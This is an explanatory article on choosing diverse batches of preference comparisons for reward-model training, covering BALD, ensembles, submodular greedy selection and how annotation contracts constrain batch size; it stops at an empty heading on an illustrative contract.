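# Diversity in batch selection of preference comparisons for reward models

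## Preference comparisons, reward models and labelling in batches

A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use the scores to train the language model to give better-liked responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores are based on human judgments, which are slow to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that 100,000 judgments at five minutes each would take over four years of full-time work. Developers therefore have good reason to choose which judgments to ask for, which is called active learning. The obvious policy is to ask about whatever the current reward model is least certain of. In practice, developers send out questions in batches, and a batch chosen this way tends to contain many near copies of one question. Methods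 for diverse batch selection try to prevent this.

### One comparison and its label

Annotators label comparisons, also called preference queries. Each comparison is a prompt with two responses, and the annotator picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, not a score or a reason, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the annotator liked the correct name, the caution or the length.

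To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response the logistic function σ of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, the gap is 0 and each response has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so annotators would pick the higher-scoring response about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities because they depend only on the gap, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

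Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices more probable. For each labelled comparison, it tries to reduce the loss −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The size of the loss's slope measures how strongly the comparison pushes on the gap. If the reward model scored the two South African answers equally, the loss would be 0.69 and the slope would have size 0.5. If GPT-4's answer, the preferred one, were ahead by 1, these would be 0.31 and 0.27. If it were behind by 1, they would be 1.31 and 0.73. A label that the model already predicted with confidence changes it very little, which is why the choice of comparisons matters.

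### Embeddings and the last layer

Most reward models are language models with a new ending. A language model turns a text into a long vector of numbers, its embedding, and a final layer turns the embedding into a prediction of the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes the conversion: the developers removed the final layer and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and response. In the simplest version the new last layer is a weighted sum,

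r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, φ(x, y) their embedding and w a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding. Liu and colleagues give the length of the embedding as 768 for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

With such a last layer, the difference in reward between two responses is w · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)). The part in brackets is the difference vector, the first prompt-response pair's embedding minus the second's. Fitting the last layer is then logistic regression, with difference vectors as inputs and the annotators' choices as outcomes. Two comparisons with almost the same difference vector are therefore almost the same question for the last layer, even if their prompts share no words. Developers who freeze the layers underneath can compute every embedding once and store it. If they train those layers too, the embeddings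 change as labels come in.

### Where the pool comes from

The pool is the stock of unlabelled comparisons that developers choose from. It grows quickly because every pair of responses to the same prompt is a possible comparison. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so a thousand prompts with ten responses each give 45,000 comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer every prompt. That makes 435 possible pairs per prompt, and their system sends one of them for labelling.

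The comparisons in a pool are closely related. In the ten-response case, each response appears in nine of the 45 pairs. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, which they attributed to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same ranking. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together as one training item improved accuracy on held-out data. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) counted only about 14,000 distinct prompts in the training set they drew on for *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, which contains 92,858 human-labelled comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

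### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

A reward model may give a comparison a probability of 0.5 for either of two reasons. It may have been trained on too few labels of the relevant kind, so that many settings of its parameters fit the data but predict different preferences. More labels reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Alternatively, annotators may be evenly divided because the responses are closely matched or the criteria are personal. This is label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more labels won't make the next annotator's choice predictable.

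Preference data contains a lot of noise. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%, where chance would give 50%. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Agreement varies with the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, and the human annotators of *TaP* (2025) reached nearly 80%.

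These rates are roughly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for modest differences in reward. If the rewards differ by 1, two independent annotators with the same underlying rewards agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%. Agreement of 75% corresponds to a difference of about 1.8.

Lasting differences in expertise and values between people explain only some of the disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices the second time. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small and the task unusual (the responses drew on the participants' own personal details), but differences between people cannot easily explain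 the inconsistency, because each participant was compared only with themselves.

A rule that selects comparisons with predicted probabilities near 0.5 picks both those the model has yet to learn and those whose labels are noisy because annotators find them hard to call. Gleave and Irving tried this rule on the Reddit summaries in 2022, and it did not significantly outperform random selection. They suspected that noise varied so much between comparisons that it masked the epistemic uncertainty.

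### Entropy, BALD and ensembles

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, researchers measure both in the same unit. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a two-way choice can have. At p = 0.73 the entropy is 0.84 bits, at 0.9 it is 0.47, and at certainty it is 0.

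Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, built a selection score on this measure and named it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. Their starting point was a distribution over the model's possible parameters θ, given the labels so far. The ideal question is the one whose answer should shrink the entropy of that distribution the most. Computing this directly is hopeless for a large model, since it means updating the whole distribution for every candidate question and every possible answer. But the expected shrinkage equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric, so one can compute it from the label's side instead:

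BALD = H(label) − average over θ of H(label given θ)

The first term is the entropy of the label after averaging the model's predictions over all plausible parameters, and it includes both kinds of uncertainty. The second is the entropy that would remain if the parameters were known, which is the noise. The difference is the epistemic part. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes the target as a comparison that the model is uncertain about but a human can answer clearly.

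Nobody can average over all the plausible parameters of a large network, so practitioners train an ensemble, several reward models that differ in their random starting point and sometimes in their share of the data. If member k of an ensemble of K gives probability p_k to the first response, the score becomes

BALD ≈ h((p₁ + … + p_K) / K) − (h(p₁) + … + h(p_K)) / K

Suppose that, in an ensemble of four, two members give a probability of 0.9 on the first comparison and two give 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The BALD score is the difference, 0.53 bits. On a second comparison, all four members give 0.5. The average again has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each member's prediction, so the score is 0. BALD therefore ranks the first comparison higher, while a rule based only on the average would rank the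 two equally.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward-model uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. Some teams train several complete reward models. Another design uses less compute by putting several small networks, or heads, on top of one frozen language model. The mean of the heads' scores is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores, so one head may score everything five points higher than the others, which raises the standard deviation even if the heads agree on every gap. *RewardUQ* therefore includes a training term that keeps each head's scores centred on zero. BALD avoids the problem because each p_k depends only on the gap between that member's own scores.

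An ensemble's uncertainty estimates depend on differences between its members. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned all of theirs from the same language model, and the correlation between the ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its actual error never exceeded 0.36. Choosing comparisons by the variance between members did no better than choosing at random. They attributed these results to the members' common origin. *RewardUQ* has since found that the starting model matters a great deal, as designs with a frozen language model do markedly better if that model has already been trained as a reward model. No method was best across all the models and datasets it tested.

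### The active-learning round

Selection takes place inside a cycle, the round:

1. Train the reward model, usually an ensemble, on all the labels collected so far.
2. Score the comparisons in the pool.
3. Choose a batch and take it out of the pool.
4. Send the batch to annotators and collect the labels.
5. Add the labels to the training data and begin again.

Melo and colleagues begin with one batch of labelled data so that they have a model for the first round of scoring. They restart the model from scratch each round so that chance effects do not carry over into the next. Melikidze and colleagues generate new responses within the round and use a large language model as the annotator. Their system matched or beat datasets built by fixed rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels, though the selection rules they introduced favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality over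 pairs that are merely uncertain.

BALD was designed to choose one comparison, get its label, update the model and then choose again, so that every choice benefits from all earlier answers. This is impractical for a large reward model. Ten thousand labels would require ten thousand retrainings, with annotators idle during each, and annotation vendors do not schedule work one question at a time. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), which is about teaching robots from comparisons, describes the trade-off. Many people can label a batch in parallel, and the model needs retraining only once per batch. However, the later comparisons in a batch are chosen without the answers to the earlier ones, so larger batches generally require more labels in total to reach the same accuracy. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) showed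 that, under idealised conditions, a batch method can approach but not exceed the performance of one-at-a-time selection.

Checking every possible batch to find the best one is infeasible, so all practical methods use shortcuts. A pool of 45,000 comparisons contains about 10⁴⁰ different batches of ten, and annotators could label each batch in 1,024 ways.

### Two meanings of "greedy"

Papers on batch selection call two different shortcuts "greedy". *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) defines greedy selection as scoring every candidate once and taking the highest scorers, as if the answers were independent. The greedy algorithm of Kirsch and colleagues adds one comparison at a time, then rescores each remaining candidate together with those already in the batch.

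Both senses of "greedy" occur in *BatchBALD*, which points out that a greedy algorithm applied to the sum of individual BALD scores reduces to picking the highest-scoring comparisons. Each comparison adds the same amount to the sum regardless of what else is in the batch, so rescoring changes nothing. The two procedures can select different batches only when the batch is scored as a whole. Houlsby and colleagues use "myopic (greedy)" differently, for choosing the next single question without planning beyond it, when the label comes back before the next choice.

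It is safer to use separate names for two ways of choosing a batch. Top-k selection scores each comparison once, independently of the others, and takes the k highest. Sequential greedy selection adds one comparison at a time and rescores the rest given those already chosen, whose labels are not yet known. If the pool contains a near copy of its highest-scoring comparison, top-k selection will usually take both, whereas sequential greedy selection with a score for the whole batch lowers the copy's score once the original has been chosen.

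## Why the most uncertain comparisons repeat one another

A reward model is rarely uncertain about just one comparison. If few of the labels so far involved poetry, the model will be uncertain about most comparisons between a poem and plain prose, so these will all have high uncertainty scores. Top-k selection then picks as many of them as fit in the batch.

### Similar comparisons get similar scores

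The linear last layer shows why uncertainty comes in regions. One of the designs in *RewardUQ* uses a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights w instead of an ensemble. For a comparison with difference vector d, the standard deviation of the predicted reward gap is then

u(d) = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

The matrix H starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and, in the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, each labelled comparison adds its own d dᵀ to it. u(d) shrinks as more labelled comparisons point in roughly the direction of d. The formula is continuous, so a small change in d changes u(d) only slightly.

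Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and earlier labels have determined the first weight far more precisely than the second, so that H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. A comparison with difference vector (1, 2) has an uncertainty of 2.02. A near copy at (1.1, 1.9) has 1.93, and a different comparison at (3, 0.5) has 1.07. A top-k batch of two therefore contains the first comparison and its near copy.

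Adding the first comparison to H lowers the near copy's uncertainty from 1.93 to 0.86 but the different comparison's only from 1.07 to 0.90, so the different comparison becomes the better second choice. Top-k selection skips this update, although a developer could make it before sending the batch out, because it uses only the difference vector and not the annotator's answer.

Ensembles have no such formula, but each member's output normally changes gradually with the embedding, and so does the disagreement between members.

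### One prompt supplies many related pairs

Pools make the problem worse because they contain many pairs for each prompt. The difference vector between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the one between 1 and 2 and the one between 2 and 3. With ten responses, the nine difference vectors between the first response and each of the others are enough to construct all 45. For a linear last layer, at most nine of the 45 comparisons are therefore linearly independent.

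Uncertainty about a single response also affects every comparison that includes it. If one of the ten responses is a poem and the other nine are prose, all nine comparisons that include the poem may score highly for the same reason. Melo and colleagues found many repeated prompts in the batches that BALD chose from the Reddit summaries.

### Scores go out of date inside the batch

Top-k selection would be harmless if labelling one comparison left the ranking of the others unchanged. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, tested that assumption on images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 20 labelled images, then repeatedly labelled the image with the highest BALD score and retrained. The ranking drifted steadily from the original. Among images that started in the top 1%, the correlation between old and new ranks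 turned negative after roughly 50 labels, because the most informative images lost their value once the model had learned from others like them.

In a second experiment, they froze the scores and kept selecting from the old ranking. Starting from 20 labels, when the classifier was 73% accurate, this worked about as well as rescoring for the next 20 labels, then fell behind. Starting from 120 labels, at 93% accuracy, it kept up for the next 50. Outdated scores therefore did the most harm early on, which is a reason to start with small batches and enlarge them later. The exact numbers won't carry over to preference data, which is much noisier than digit labels.

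### What a second label is worth

Suppose a reward model has not yet learned whether annotators prefer factual answers that include a note of caution, and assigns probability 0.5 to each possibility. In one comparison, only the first response includes such a note. Annotators choose that response with probability 0.9 if they prefer the notes and 0.1 if they don't. These are the probabilities from the earlier ensemble example, so the BALD score is again 0.531 bits, and the remaining 0.469 bits of the label's entropy are noise.

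Suppose the developer sends the same comparison to a second annotator. After the first label, the hypothesis that predicted it has a probability of 0.9. The chance that the second annotator gives the same answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.680 bits. Subtracting the 0.469 bits of noise leaves 0.211 bits of information. This figure is the same whichever answer the first annotator gives, so the developer can calculate it before collecting either label.

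The pool also has a comparison about an unrelated question, such as whether annotators like bulleted lists. This question is just as uncertain, but one hypothesis gives a particular label a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, so labeling the comparison would provide 0.278 bits of information. Learning about notes of caution doesn't change that amount.

| Batch of two | Sum of separate BALD scores | Information from both labels |
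|---|---|---|
| Same comparison twice | 1.062 bits | 0.742 bits |
| First comparison and the unrelated one | 0.809 bits | 0.809 bits |

The copy scores 0.531 and the unrelated comparison scores 0.278, so top-k selection picks the copy and produces the worse batch.

The second label still has some value because the first may be wrong. If annotators always answered as the true hypothesis predicts, one label would identify that hypothesis and a repeat would add nothing. With noisy labels, a repeat can even be more informative than a new comparison. If the hypotheses about bulleted lists had predicted 0.75 and 0.25, that comparison would have provided only 0.189 bits, less than the 0.211 bits from asking about notes of caution again.

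Repeats are even more useful when labels are as noisy as real preference data. Two annotators agree 82% of the time when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which is high for preference labels. With 0.8 and 0.2 they agree 68% of the time, which is within the usual range. The first label then gives 0.278 bits and a second on the same comparison gives 0.182, about two-thirds as much. A few near copies in a batch are therefore a modest waste, but long runs of them are much worse. In the 0.9 example, a third label adds 0.120 bits and a fourth adds 0.060, and no number of labels can give more than the 1 bit needed to tell the two hypotheses apart.

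### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

Diminishing returns of this kind have a formal name. A measure f on sets is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B), whenever A is contained in B and x is not in B

In the example, f is the information from all the labels in the batch. The copy adds 0.531 bits to an empty batch but only 0.211 to a batch that already contains the original. The unrelated comparison adds 0.278 bits to either batch, which the definition also allows.

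The information in a batch is the joint entropy of its labels minus their noise. Kirsch and colleagues proved in *BatchBALD* that this measure is always submodular if the labels are independent once the parameters are known. Under that independence, the noise of separate labels adds up. The joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate entropies, and it is lower when the labels carry overlapping information. The assumption can fail in practice, for example when an annotator sees the same comparison twice and remembers the first answer. The second label then adds less information than the formula gives.

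Submodularity makes sequential greedy selection reliable. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed in 1978 that the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible batch. Their result requires a fixed batch size k and a measure that is submodular, monotone (an extra comparison never lowers it) and zero for an empty batch. Information is zero for an empty batch, and it is monotone because a further label cannot reduce the information expected from the others.

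To prove this, call the difference between the best batch's value and the current batch's value the shortfall. Because the measure is monotone, adding all k comparisons from the best batch would make up at least the whole shortfall. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/k of the shortfall. Sequential greedy selection takes the comparison with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value is missing, which is always below 1/e and is 35% for a batch of ten.

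Top-k selection guarantees much less. It always includes the best single comparison, which is worth at least 1/k as much as the best batch. But if its other choices all duplicate that comparison and the labels have no noise, the whole batch is worth no more than that comparison alone.

The 63% guarantee applies to the measure as the current reward model computes it. If the model's probabilities are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the model may learn little from a high-scoring batch. The guarantee also compares batches of the same size chosen all at once, so it doesn't measure how many labels a developer would save over random selection.

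### Larger batches and larger pools

Suppose a developer wants ten comparisons from a pool that contains ten copies of a comparison about notes of caution and many unrelated comparisons that would each provide 0.278 bits. Top-k selection takes the ten copies. Their separate scores add up to 5.31 bits, but their labels together provide less than 1 bit. Sequential greedy selection takes one copy and nine of the other comparisons, for a total of 3.03 bits. The difference between the methods disappears if the batch includes the whole pool, but batches are usually a small part of the pool.

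Classification experiments show the same pattern. When Kirsch and colleagues raised the batch size from 1 to 40 on handwritten digits, top-k selection by BALD produced a much less accurate model for the same number of labels. With sequential greedy selection and a score for the whole batch, accuracy fell only slightly at 40. In *Minimum-Margin Active Learning*, Jiang and Gupta (2019) tested margin sampling, which takes the items closest to the model's decision boundary, on two commercial datasets with batches of up to 50,000. Its results worsened relative to random selection as batches grew.

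A larger pool offers more to choose from, but it can also make the selected comparisons more alike. A batch of 100 is the most uncertain tenth of a pool of 1,000 but the most uncertain thousandth of a pool of 100,000. If the comparisons were spread evenly over a plane with one peak of uncertainty, the larger pool would shrink the radius of the selected area to a tenth. Distances shrink more slowly in an embedding with thousands of dimensions, but larger pools often come from generating more responses to the same prompts, which adds near copies.

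Jiang and Gupta showed this narrowing in a simulation with two classes of points on a plane. They trained 25 models on resampled versions of 40 labelled points and picked the 50 candidates, out of 8,000, on which the models disagreed most. The picks fell in a narrow region, shaped like two cones, where disagreement was highest. With more candidates, all 50 could come from an even smaller part of that region. Differences among an ensemble's models therefore don't guarantee a varied batch.

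Kirsch and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates by copying every digit image and adding slight noise. Top-k selection by BALD needed 120 labels to reach 90% accuracy with no duplicates, 160 with one duplicate of each image, 280 with two and 300 with four. Selection by the whole-batch score needed about 100 in every case. With two duplicates, top-k selection did worse than random choice.

### Gleave and Irving's negative result

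Evidence from language reward models is harder to interpret. In the best-known case, Gleave and Irving failed to beat random selection on the Reddit summaries with an ensemble of 417-million-parameter reward models. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that ranked highest under the selection rule. They tried selecting by closeness to 0.5, by variance between members, and by Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and takes the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward. Thompson sampling did no better over five runs, and none of the rules helped on news articles either.

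The experiment could have shown only a limited gain, because a reward model of the same size trained on the full dataset agreed with annotators on only 61.8% of the Reddit test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the result conflicted with earlier successes in simulated robotics and Atari games, and researchers have explained it in different ways.

Gleave and Irving mainly blamed poor uncertainty estimates, which they attributed to the ensemble members sharing a starting model. To check the estimates, they replaced the annotators with a model trained on all the labels, so that the true probabilities were known. The correlation between uncertainty and error was weak, rising only from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supported their suspicion about the shared starting model, finding that reward models are less diverse when their base models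 share pretraining data.

Melo and colleagues accepted that the estimates were biased but added a second cause of BALD's failure, redundant batches. On the same Reddit data, with an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model of 7 billion parameters, BALD again did no better than random selection. Using models of 70 and 140 billion parameters didn't help. When they combined the BALD score with a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen, they needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection. BALD and the combined method used the same kind of ensemble, so poor estimates alone cannot account for BALD's failure. The estimates may still have been poor, and the diversity term may have produced most of the improvement, although removing either part made the results worse.

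Redundancy is a less convincing explanation of Gleave and Irving's own result. The best of 16 random comparisons is, on average, at about the 94th percentile of the pool, whereas a top-k batch of 100 from the whole pool would come from the top 0.1%. The selected comparisons therefore came from a much wider part of the pool, and near copies seldom appeared in the same draw of 16. This reduces redundancy but doesn't remove it, because later draws can still select the same kind of question.

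Most comparisons in a pool may also be about equally informative, in which case no selection rule can gain much. Gleave and Irving raised this possibility, and Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, argue something similar for newer models. They studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection won no more often than random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. They suggest that fresh responses from a capable model already make a rich pool, but they tested only one active rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule chose prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, then pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. It had no diversity term, and a large predicted difference is closer to confidence about a comparison than to uncertainty.

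A developer could separate these explanations by labeling comparisons with a gold reward model and retraining after each label, which would rule out redundancy within a batch. One arm of the experiment would select comparisons by the ensemble's scores. The other would select them by how much each label actually improves accuracy on held-out comparisons, an upper bound that Gleave and Irving proposed estimating.

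| Main cause of the failure | Ensemble's scores, one label at a time | Actual improvement, one label at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Poor uncertainty estimates | No better than random | Better than random |
| Redundant batches | Better than random | Better than random |
| Comparisons equally informative | No better than random | Little better than random |

If redundancy were the main cause, the ensemble's advantage would also shrink as the developer raised the batch size, and rescoring within the batch would restore some of that advantage. If redundancy were only part of the cause, rescoring would still help, but less than it would if the uncertainty estimates were accurate.

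## How annotation contracts set the batch size

A developer could avoid much of this redundancy by labelling a few comparisons at a time and retraining in between, but human annotation rarely works that way. Developers usually buy labels from vendors that recruit, train and pay annotators. A vendor expects thousands of comparisons a week, on a schedule agreed in advance.

### Price, length and deliveries

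Few buyers publish their contract terms. The fullest account comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on such a purchase at Hugging Face. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, he describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with more data in the later weeks, and puts the price of a smaller contract like this at about $500,000. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, he repeats the price but not the six weeks. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, gives six weeks as the delivery period for Hugging Face's own purchase. His "typical" contract may therefore draw heavily on that one purchase, so six weeks is better read as an example than as an industry rule.

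The largest customers spend far more. Contrary Research reports in a profile of the vendor Surge AI that Meta spent $150 million with the company in 2024 and that Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. It isn't possible to tell from these sums how many comparisons the customers bought, because Surge AI also sells expert-written examples, safety testing and simulated environments for training AI agents. It charges by the project and publishes no prices.

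None of these accounts gives a minimum order, but Lambert reports that vendors have trouble finding enough annotators and prioritize well-known customers and those with large budgets. A small or new customer may therefore wait a long time for data, which discourages small orders even without a formal minimum.

### Training and the first weeks

Before annotators begin, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor finds people who can follow them. About 200 annotators in the United States worked on *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of rated responses from the chip company NVIDIA. They had definitions of every rating level and some worked examples, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that applicants first had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments.

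NVIDIA's later dataset, which Wang and colleagues describe, has 40,476 comparisons and needed many more annotators, over 6,400 from 77 countries and regions. The vendors required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Three to five annotators judged each comparison independently and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. That is only about 20 to 30 judgments per annotator in the final dataset, which is little work for each person the vendors had to recruit and screen.

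Collecting several judgments per comparison also raises the cost of a batch. With three annotators per comparison, a batch of 5,000 comparisons requires 15,000 judgments. The repeated judgments help with quality control. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped any comparison on which even those three differed widely. But the developer pays for this deliberate repetition on top of any that the selection method adds by choosing similar comparisons.

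Labels often improve only after the contract has started. Lambert describes the first weeks as calibration, when the buyer checks early labels and both sides adjust the goals and methods. Buyers throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality and hope to see the data improving their model by week four or five. The buyer also has to be ready. According to Interconnects, the Hugging Face team couldn't get meaningful improvements in time and spent the last weeks collecting comparisons of responses from models it had little confidence in.

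Vendors may also differ in the labels they deliver. In the NVIDIA data, annotators from Scale AI mostly rated one response clearly better, while those from Translated, who handled the other languages, rated more pairs as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, making the responses more alike. If training is the reason, a developer who changes vendors halfway through a contract may see the labels shift even if the comparisons don't change.

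### Why vendors need a steady queue

Lambert writes that vendors decide weeks or months ahead who will work on what, much as AI laboratories allocate large computing jobs. Customers have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks in advance, so a developer who postpones a batch to finish retraining can't assume that the same people will be free a week later.

Employment terms also favour large batches. Surge AI's annotators are contractors, so the company's labour costs rise and fall with the volume of work, and Contrary Research notes that the workers bear the resulting swings in income. Contractors with an empty queue have good reason to take other work, and any replacements would have to learn the instructions from scratch. *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (Emam, Chu and colleagues, 2021) likewise justifies large batches in image labelling as a way to keep a large group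 of annotators occupied.

Batches also have advantages for the buyer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt to do without them. Annotators from Scale AI compared responses from a model that had already learned from almost all the previous labels. Data collection, reward-model training and language-model training ran together, so a bug in any of them stopped everything. Scale AI had to adapt its quality checks to give results almost immediately, and the reward model might already have trained on some of a poor annotator's labels before the checks caught the problem. The researchers concluded that batches were the right compromise because they leave more time to check the labels. They also noted that batch active learning methods would then apply, with the language model's own responses as the pool.

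### Batch sizes in laboratories and in research

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks while collecting 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Anthropic hired annotators directly through MTurk and Upwork instead of using a vendor. Early on, about 20 people produced 80% of the data.

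Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of language models, lists 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first six weeks produced only 14% of the total. The batches grew because Meta added annotators and the existing ones became faster. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model with reinforcement learning during the project, so the model changed less often than new batches arrived.

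The later batches were also harder to label. As the chat model improved, its responses became more alike in quality, and annotators more often marked one as only negligibly better or said they were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice on 80.7% of test comparisons where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those where they rated it negligibly better or were unsure. The largest deliveries therefore had a higher share of noisy labels.

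Research on active learning generally uses far smaller batches. Kirsch and colleagues used batches of 1 to 40 in their digit experiments, and Emam and colleagues selected 1,000 images at a time from about a million. Gleave and Irving used 4,096 labels in one entire experiment, fewer than Anthropic collected in an average week. Jiang and Gupta's batches of up to 50,000 are an exception, but they were for classification.

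The number of rounds differs as well. A researcher who collects 5,000 labels in batches of 100 can retrain the model 50 times. A developer with a six-week contract sends six batches of 5,000 comparisons each. A method that does well with many small batches may do worse with a few large ones, so developers need tests at the batch sizes they plan to use.

### Fixed pools and live conversations

Batch selection is possible only if the comparisons exist before the annotators start. In the pool-based workflow, a developer collects prompts, generates responses and then decides which comparisons to send. Wang and colleagues did this with prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and generated the two responses to each prompt with different models from a set of 17. For variety, they sampled prompts separately from groups defined by topic and complexity for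 WildChat and by language for ShareGPT. This stratified sampling spreads a batch over known categories, but it doesn't use a reward model's uncertainty and can't detect near copies within a category.

A fixed pool can include longer conversations. Wang and colleagues kept users' original messages, had language models write the assistant's earlier replies, and asked for a preference only on the final reply. Users' later messages may then fit the replies before them less well than they would in a real conversation.

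In the live workflow, annotators write the prompts themselves. Anthropic's annotators typed a message, chose between two responses and continued the conversation with the one they chose. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Meta's annotators also wrote a prompt before choosing between two responses. There is no pool to select from, because each comparison is created just before it is labeled, and in a conversation the next prompt may depend on the previous choice.

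Developers can still encourage variety in live data, though less precisely. Meta drew the two responses in each comparison from different versions of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. It asked annotators for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, so they gave annotators several versions of the model at once.

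A developer could also generate several responses to a live prompt and use the reward model to choose which two to show. This would select responses within one prompt, without considering the rest of the batch, and the annotator would have to wait for it. Bai and colleagues did something similar, usually generating 16 candidate responses and using a reward model to pick the better ones. Annotators complained that the conversations had slowed down, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

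A pool can also become outdated, because reward models need comparisons between responses like those they will later score. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the language model changes, so Meta collected new preferences with its latest model before each round of tuning. If a developer retrains the language model halfway through a contract, the unused part of the pool consists of an older model's responses. The developer can generate new responses to the same prompts, but must then compute new embeddings and scores before selecting again.

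### AI annotators allow more rounds

Some developers use a language model as the annotator. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets from 2023. An AI annotator needs no training course or weekly shift, and it can label 100 comparisons as readily as 5,000. A developer could collect 30,000 labels in 300 rounds of 100 instead of six rounds of 5,000, as long as it could afford the computing cost of retraining the reward model and rescoring the pool each time.

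The drawback of AI labels is that the reward model learns the AI annotator's preferences, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite GPT-4's 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and its tendency to prefer its own responses. GPT-4's successors are much more capable, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily share the preferences of the people a developer wants to serve. Wang and colleagues also observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, despite having the strongest models. Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows how they balance human and AI labels in their latest models.

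A developer might combine AI and human labels by running many small rounds with AI labels before a contract begins, then using the improved reward model to select the first batch for human annotators. The benefit would depend on how closely the AI labels match the human annotators' preferences.

### An illustrative contract

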